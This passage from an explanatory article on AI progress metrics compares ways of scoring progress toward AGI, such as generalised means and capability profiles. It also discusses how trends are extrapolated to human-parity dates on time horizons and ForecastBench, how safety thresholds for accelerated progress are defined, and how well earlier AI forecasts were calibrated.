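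| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides its 10 points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, each of the five branches is worth 2 points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4, deduction and understanding other minds 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7.

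The paper describes the tasks and gives examples but doesn't provide a fixed test. A person judges whether a system can do the tasks, using the best evaluations available at the time. High scores on particular datasets are usually necessary for full marks but not sufficient. Grading this way makes the measure harder to game than an automatic benchmark, but it also means two careful graders could reach different totals.

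Each ability has a baseline of zero points and a threshold of full marks, and performance above the threshold earns no extra points. A model that far surpasses every mathematician still gets 10 points for mathematics. The score can therefore measure progress toward the level of a proficient adult, but not how far a system has gone beyond it.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that it could not carry new information from one session to another. For example, it couldn't summarise the ending of a draft novel a user had shown it the day before, or apply a format it had learned earlier that week. GPT-4 also scored zero, so this domain contributed nothing to the 30-point rise in the total.

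The choice of domains affects the total even though the weights are equal. Three of the ten domains concern memory, while only one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties does (learning is a separate faculty). Merging the three into one domain, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 29%. The paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable.

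These scores are also old. The project's page, which shares the title *A Definition of AGI*, lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not measure the models of 2026.

### Fourati's generalised means

A total of 57% doesn't reveal that one of the ten scores is zero. To Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, this is a serious fault, since a system that entirely lacks an essential ability isn't general, however good it is at everything else. He proposes a family of averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees:

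M = ((x₁^k + x₂^k + … + xₙ^k) / n)^(1/k),

where x₁ to xₙ are the scores in the n domains. When k is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As k approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as k falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the capped profile above (1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1), the results are 0.75, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.10.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of k. He calculates the average of M over all values from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the area under a curve, and uses that as the measure of progress. His results for the two models, in per cent, are:

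| Value of k | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

(His ordinary mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% in *A Definition of AGI*.)

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, even though a single zero score would normally make it zero, because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. He describes this as a stability constant, but it has a large effect on the result. If the floor is 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to 39%, and its average over all values of k rises from 24% to 36%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to clearly distinguish a millionth of an adult's ability from a hundredth, so the 24% is uncertain.

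The measure also rises sharply when a model first gains some ability in its worst domain. Fourati simulates a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 in every other domain. The ordinary mean rises by 3 points, to 61%. By the same method, the average over all values of k rises from 24% to about 55%, a much bigger gain than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would be right if the lack of memory were holding back everything else, but GPT-5 was already useful for a great deal of work without it.

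Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with benchmark results. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because a score on a puzzle test isn't a share of the distance to AGI, and with so many benchmarks to choose from, one can find a match for almost any percentage.

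He also applies the method to 17 benchmarks that Google used to present Gemini 3 Pro. That model scores highest at every value of k, with an average of 67%, but the order of the models below it depends on the averaging rule. Calculated from the scores he lists, GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by ordinary mean (58% to 57%) but behind it by harmonic mean (11% to 17%).

Part of this reversal comes from a small difference on one very hard mathematics contest, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have been 14%. Most people would presumably score close to zero on the same contest. These benchmark scores are raw percentages with no human threshold, so a strict average may lower a model's result because a test is hard rather than because the model is weaker than people.

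*A Definition of AGI* concedes the central criticism, that a simple sum can hide a critical failure. It gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and so would suffer from a kind of amnesia. It recommends reporting the scores in all ten domains along with the total. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. The two differ mainly over which number should go in the headline, and a reader couldn't tell from either number that the missing ability is memory.

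### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues would report a system's percentile in their representative sample of adults separately for each of ten faculties, with no overall score. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

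They describe three patterns such a profile might show. A system below the median person in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at everything, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result.

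Requiring all ten scores to be above the median is much stricter than requiring an average above it. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would pass. "Human-level" is therefore a misleading name for the requirement, because most people would fail it. That doesn't make the requirement wrong for AI, since a person with a weak memory can ask a colleague for help.

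Burnell and colleagues choose different faculties from *A Definition of AGI*, and the two choices would favour different systems. They report speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives it a tenth of the total score. Without the speed domain, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 60%. Burnell and colleagues also treat social cognition and metacognition as whole faculties, while *A Definition of AGI* gives understanding other minds 2 points out of 100.

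The main drawback of the profile is that nobody can yet draw one properly. The three examples in the paper are hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so models may have trained on the answers. In an accompanying post, the researchers announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, to design tests for five of the abilities.

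### One model, several verdicts

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much the choice of framework matters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that there is no generally accepted test of AGI.

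Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed a list of ten very different tasks. They would take success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Only completed tasks count, so a system that got 95% of the way on all ten would score zero. A system could fail two tasks completely and still meet the standard, whereas in *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus wrote with 32 other people, a system that failed completely in two domains would lose 20 points.

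The consultancy Forrester applied its own definition of AGI, published 13 months earlier, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and found that Astra met it at the first of four stages. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

| Framework | What counts as success | Astra's position |
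|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Matching the median person's efficiency in new games | Reached, with its maker's memory features |
| Forrester's definition | The first of four stages | Reached |
| Turing's Imitation Game | Conversation like a human's | AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 100% across ten domains | The project's page has no score for it |
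| Google DeepMind's profile | The 99th percentile in ten faculties | Unknown, because several faculties lack good tests |

So Astra passes the narrow or lenient standards it has been tested against, but it has no result yet under the broadest frameworks. These verdicts don't contradict one another, because each applies to a different threshold or set of domains.

AGI Society also lists results that OpenAI reported for Astra on several kinds of work, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on a test of computer use (OSWorld 2.0), 57.9% on a programming test (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The list includes no human scores, so 41.4% could be better or worse than a competent person would do. The scores therefore don't show whether Astra's abilities are uneven or whether automation is its weakest domain. None of the five rules above can combine these results until each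 test has a baseline and a threshold.

A company with several models presents a further complication. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what another system did. The same caution applies to any profile built from the best score in each domain. If one model has P values of 1.0 in mathematics and 0.1 in memory, and another has the reverse, the combined profile shows 1.0 in both domains, although neither model has a capped mean above 0.55.

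## Trend forecasts: from distance closed to a date

A value of P becomes a forecast when combined with a rate of progress. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, GPT-5 had closed 57% of the distance from the average human to the top performer in August 2025, and the best models were closing about 21% of that distance a year. At that pace, models would close the remaining 43% in about two years and match the top performer in the autumn of 2027. The parity date is the date on which a fitted trend meets a human reference.

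### Three curves

Forecasters usually choose the curve according to the kind of score. In the table, s is the current score and t the threshold.

| Kind of score | Usual curve | Time left until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability inferred from many tests, such as the ECI | Straight line, rising r units a year | (t − s) / r |
| Percentage on one test | S-curve, with log-odds rising k a year | (log-odds of t − log-odds of s) / k |
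| Time horizon | Exponential, doubling every d months | d × log₂(t / s) |

Forecasting a percentage requires an S-curve because the percentage can't exceed 100. Suppose the best score on a test was 20% last year and is 50% now. A straight line predicts 80% next year and 110% the year after. In log-odds, the score rose from −1.39 to 0, and repeating that increase gives 80% next year and 94% the year after.

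The S-curve and the exponential are straight lines on a transformed scale, so all three forecasts divide the remaining distance by a speed. The baseline b doesn't appear in any of the formulas, so two people who fit the same trend with different baselines will report different values of P but the same date.

An error in the threshold does change the date:

error in date ≈ error in threshold / slope of the trend at the threshold.

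On an S-curve, the slope at the threshold depends on where the threshold is. If log-odds rise by 1.5 a year, raising the threshold from 50% to 55% delays the parity date by less than two months, while raising it from 90% to 95% delays it by six months.

An error in the estimated speed of progress shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. If progress is 10% slower than the forecaster thinks, the wait is 11% longer, which is about a month for a threshold one year away and more than a year for one ten years away. If progress is linear, a given error in the threshold shifts the date by the same number of months in both cases. The human reference therefore matters most for near-term forecasts.

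### The Policy Lab's date for the top performer

The Lab fits a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each release date and finds where the line crosses each human group's score.

| Group | Capability | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 |

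The line rises 3.98 units in 58 months, or about 0.82 a year. The Lab gives the last date a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but notes that this leaves out uncertainty about the top performer's score. If that score is wrong by 0.5, the date moves by 0.5/0.82 years, or just over seven months, which is more than the five months either way in the stated interval.

An error of 0.5 is quite possible, because the score of 4.53 depends on only two people's results. In the earlier example of a single test, a result of 85% instead of 90% would lower the threshold by 0.46 and bring the date forward by seven months. A result of 95% would raise it by 0.75 and delay the date by 11 months.

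Suppose the threshold has a standard error of 0.5, or 7.3 months. The Lab's interval implies a standard error of about 2.6 months from everything else. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is

√(7.3² + 2.6²) ≈ 7.7 months,

and the 95% interval runs from about July 2026 to January 2029. It is 30 months wide instead of ten.

The slope has held up better than one might expect. The line puts the best models at 3.43 in June 2026, and the rough conversion in the section on common scales gives 3.48 for Claude Fable 5, which was released that month.

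### From 16 hours to a working month

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon must double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times to reach a working month of 167 hours. METR's January 2026 figures include three doubling times, each for a trend starting in a different year.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time for 3.4 doublings | Date reached |
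|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 440 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | About 660 days | January 2028 |

The choice of trend moves the date by almost a year, and the required success rate matters about as much. An 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success on month-long tasks adds 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 15 months. All of these dates will be too late if Mythos Preview's true horizon was well above METR's minimum of 16 hours.

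### A 125-fold disagreement worth 14 months

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when an AI company will have an "automated coder". They define this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In their April 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon this requires was one year, and Lifland's was 125 years.

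Lifland showed how much the threshold matters in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. With Kokotajlo's settings, their model gave a date of June 2028. Changing the current doubling time from Kokotajlo's 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028, and changing the threshold from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029. That is within a month of the date from Lifland's settings, so the threshold accounts for most of the difference between them.

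Still, 14 months is a small effect for a 125-fold change. Multiplying a horizon by 125 takes about seven doublings, which would last 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Two assumptions in the model shorten this. First, each doubling may take less time than the one before, because a system that can plan a one-year project may need to learn little more to plan a two-year one. Second, AI speeds up AI research. By the time the horizon reaches a year, AI is doing much of the programming at AI companies, so the remaining doublings take less time.

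A simplified calculation shows how strong the assumption about doublings is. It assumes that the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours in April 2026 (a fifth of Mythos Preview's 16 hours), that a work-year is 2,000 hours, and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Months to a 1-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 42 | 73 | 31 |
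| 5% less than the one before | 34 | 51 | 17 |
| 10% less than the one before | 28 | 37 | 9 |

In the last row, all future doublings together take no more than 45 months, however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so every threshold is reached by then. The forecast depends less on the threshold than on how quickly the doublings get shorter, which nobody has measured well.

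Lifland gives two main reasons why he and Kokotajlo disagree about the threshold. Kokotajlo thinks that an automated coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must take over are shorter, partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that AI's horizon only needs to be long enough to start growing faster than the length of the tasks it has to do, an argument Lifland says he doesn't fully understand.

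A reader objected that the milestone is vague because no company will face the choice between its engineers and its AI. Losing all the engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to a saving, and the definition leaves unclear where on that range the milestone lies. The forecasters conceded this but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. The Project has since added other ways to locate the milestone, including how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

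### AI 2027's "benchmarks and gaps"

A benchmark trend can at best predict when models will master that benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to add the time from then until models are useful in real work. They wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Their target was a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

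Lifland and Jurkovic start with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and set the threshold at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person would average. The top AI score at the time was about 0.6. Their fitted S-curve, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of about 2.0, crossed the threshold in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

They then listed what a system that had mastered RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

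| Gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, with 80% reliability | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. A simulation combines the full ranges, shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and adjusts for delays and unreleased models. In April 2025 the median date was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. After corrections in May, Lifland's median moved to 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

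The method rightly treats the end of a benchmark as an intermediate point, but only the first step follows a measured trend in benchmark scores. Lifland and Jurkovic had data on time horizons and costs, and they say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For most gaps, they chose a low and a high value and took the geometric mean as the median. Lifland's range for speed and cost is 1 to 48 months, which gives a median of √48, or about 6.9 months. Nobody can check the high end, but raising it to 96 months would have increased the median to 9.8 months, about three months longer.

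### Tasks with no trend yet

Some abilities are too new to have a trend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), Erdil argued that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. If models score near zero on a robotics test, a straight line through their scores may put success decades or centuries away. Fitting an S-curve doesn't solve the problem, because when scores are near zero, a few lucky answers can change the slope enormously.

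Erdil gives an early example of turning the share of distance closed into a date. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much progress toward human-level ability the field had made in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers to estimate that the rest would take a century or more. If an expert answers 10%, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years. This calculation assumes a constant rate of progress.

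Erdil would instead estimate how hard a task is from the resources the human brain uses. He considers computing power and training data sufficient for most tasks, so the remaining problem is finding a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes this will take somewhere between the computation the field has already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten equally likely. If the field's total computation grows 1,000-fold by 2030, that would cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten, for a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

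This is also a fraction of a distance on a log scale, but Erdil reads it as a probability because he doesn't know where the threshold is. The range is so wide that the answer depends mostly on his assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

A parity date is most informative when someone publishes it in advance and keeps measuring. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' probability estimates for future events with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A program generates the rest from databases, with questions such as whether an inflation rate will rise.

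The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because forecasters answer different questions, the benchmark also adjusts scores for question difficulty.

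In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. With the coin-flip score as the baseline,

P = (0.25 − 0.101) / (0.25 − 0.081) ≈ 0.88.

The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line has them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was 0.020 short of the superforecasters. At 0.016 a year, closing that gap would take 15 months, until May 2026. The published date of November 2026 is six months later because GPT-4.5 scored better than the fitted line.

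Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines for the two kinds of question. The line for market questions reached parity in March 2026 and the line for database questions in June 2026. The overall date is later than both, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question, so no single model was as good overall as the two leaders combined.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, and the institute acknowledges that the uncertainty is wide. But the result is close to what the trend line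 predicted, about four months early and well within the interval.

However, the systems that reached parity differed in kind from those used to fit the line. The models in the October forecast had simple instructions and no access to news. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Cassi's system also compares its forecasts on market questions with the market price and reconsiders any large disagreement. This comparison step improved one version's score by nearly 0.01, equivalent to about seven months of progress on the fitted line.

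Market prices had already distorted the October results. GPT-4.5's instructions included the prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Its forecast equaled the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

### Objections to the human score

The superforecasters' score dates from July 2024. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies on other models to link the two sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

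The comparison also favours the humans in another way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post, also published on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The human threshold is therefore the score of a panel, though one whose members didn't talk to one another.

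The human score also depends heavily on a small number of market questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, found that superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved database questions, yet each kind counts for half of their score. If adjusted scores on market questions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√57, or 0.013, which adds about 0.007 to the uncertainty of the overall score. With a trend of 0.016 a year, a difference of 0.007 moves the parity date by about five months.

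People may also have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI. If their score improves by 0.004 a year and the models' score by 0.016, the gap closes by 0.012 a year, and GPT-4.5's gap of 0.020 would take 20 months to close instead of 15. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would measure any such improvement directly.

Contests with live human opponents also suggest near parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. Four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. In a separate contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan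 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The earlier team results show that fitting a line to a short series can mislead. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. A straight line through those four results predicts that the AI team would fall further behind by 3.5 points a quarter and never reach parity, but by spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points.

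The choice of scale matters little here. In March 2026 ForecastBench adopted the Brier Index, which gives 50% for coin-flip guesses and 100% for perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the change doesn't affect the rankings. It does bend the trend slightly. If the index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, which fits those two values, a line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 reaches the superforecasters' score about two months later than it does in Brier points. Over a longer extrapolation, the two scales could give very different dates.

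### Safety thresholds as departures from a trend

A fitted trend can also serve as a threshold. AI companies have promised extra precautions if AI begins to speed up its own development, but they define that point differently. Anthropic's policy uses twice the normal rate of progress, OpenAI's uses five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum of progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

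They reconcile the companies' figures by counting the extra progress. Five times the normal rate for three months yields 15 months of progress, 12 of them extra. Twice the normal rate for a year yields 24 months of progress, also with 12 extra.

The test compares a company's newest leading model with an earlier one released at least three months before. If C is a model's ECI score, the recent rate is

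r = (C of new model − C of earlier model) / time between releases,

and a company crosses the threshold when r is at least 5 times r₀, the rate in a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed, because otherwise a steady acceleration would keep raising the trend and might never count as a departure from it.

Anterola and colleagues apply the test to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart by Anthropic. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That gain equals 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the 16.4 points a year that Anthropic's models gained from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This ratio is below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of 30 points in those 134 days, instead of 16, to cross it.

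The choice of the earlier period could reverse this result. The proposal allows r₀ to come from 2024 alone or from 2018 to 2024, and the worked example uses models from 2024 and early 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved about half as fast before April 2024 as afterwards. If Anthropic's r₀ were lower by the same factor of 1.95, it would be 8.4 points a year, and Mythos Preview's ratio would be 5.2, just over the threshold. This estimate is crude because it mixes two versions of the index. Even so, a rule that companies have to follow should specify the period.

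The test doesn't need a human reference, so it avoids the hardest part of forecasting a parity date. Changing the zero or the unit of the index doesn't affect the ratio. But the test needs an interval scale, so Lewis's objections apply to it. It also amplifies errors in the scores over short periods. Over three months, a one-point error in a model's score changes the annual rate by four points, or about a quarter of r₀.

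A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold. A 30-point gain over 134 days meets the threshold, while the same gain over 201 days gives a ratio of only 3.3. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, which outsiders often don't know, and suggest that auditors may have to check it.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, since a large purchase of computing power could have the same effect. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more precautions whatever its cause. They also acknowledge that the test measures past progress. Mythos Preview's score reflects progress Anthropic made before it could use the model for research, so any speed-up the model causes will appear only in its successors' scores.

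## Calibration: how well such forecasts have done

A forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance is well calibrated if about eight of them happen. For a quantity such as a benchmark score or a parity date, forecasters usually give intervals, and the test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain it, and if only half do, the intervals are too narrow.

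A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones, and it gives the best expected score to people who state what they really believe. The Brier score, which ForecastBench used at first, is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states a probability of q, her expected Brier score is

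0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

The table compares this with a rule that uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets her best expected Brier score by stating 70%. Scoring her on the plain difference between forecast and outcome would encourage her to exaggerate, because she would expect to do best by claiming certainty.

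An average error near zero doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated. A forecaster who is 20 points too high on two benchmarks and 20 points too low on two others has an average error of zero. But if her 80% intervals extend only 10 points either side of her forecasts, none of them contains the true score.

### Why many benchmarks can amount to one test

Suppose a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% intervals for ten benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, all ten scores fall inside their intervals only 11% of the time. If a single surge in AI progress moves all ten scores together, all ten fall inside 80% of the time and outside the other 20%. In that case, the ten results give only as much evidence about the forecaster's calibration as one result would.

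Most real cases are somewhere between these two. If the errors on n benchmarks all have the same spread and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks count as 1.7 independent tests and a hundred benchmarks count as 2.0. Forecasts from several different years would add more information than another hundred benchmarks from the same year.

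One such surge came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. Anyone who had just made cautious forecasts for both benchmarks fell behind on both because of the same model.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey around that time in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most came through its posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most people do.

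The last two columns of the table show how much of the predicted gain happened (P, with the median forecast as the threshold) and how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% | 87% |
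| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% | 73% |

Respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were 20 points too low for Cybench, partly because many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous. They were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI found puzzling. Faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in that benchmark could explain the error, because they may have prevented any model that hadn't memorised answers from reaching the predicted 88%.

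The largest error was on revenue, which reached nearly twice the median forecast. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

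Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals contained the result, or 81%. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration, because the 684 intervals test the respondents against only five outcomes, which are related. If RE-Bench scores had stalled at 0.7, most of its 149 intervals would probably have missed the result. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters. Recorded results can also change. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

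The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% every time would have scored. This is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because all three levels would rise 12% of the time if the probabilities were right and the questions independent.

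In an older tournament, forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament's 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto reports that the forecasters' logarithmic scores, which are higher when forecasters gave more probability to what happened, averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions about continuous quantities.

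### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She overestimated most of the benchmarks and underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and in August she scored some of them early.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The existing trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher median because recent progress might have been faster. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. It may never be possible to score them cleanly, because METR's older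 tests become unreliable above 16 hours and its newer ones contain different tasks. She had expected this problem and allowed for a result too long to measure.

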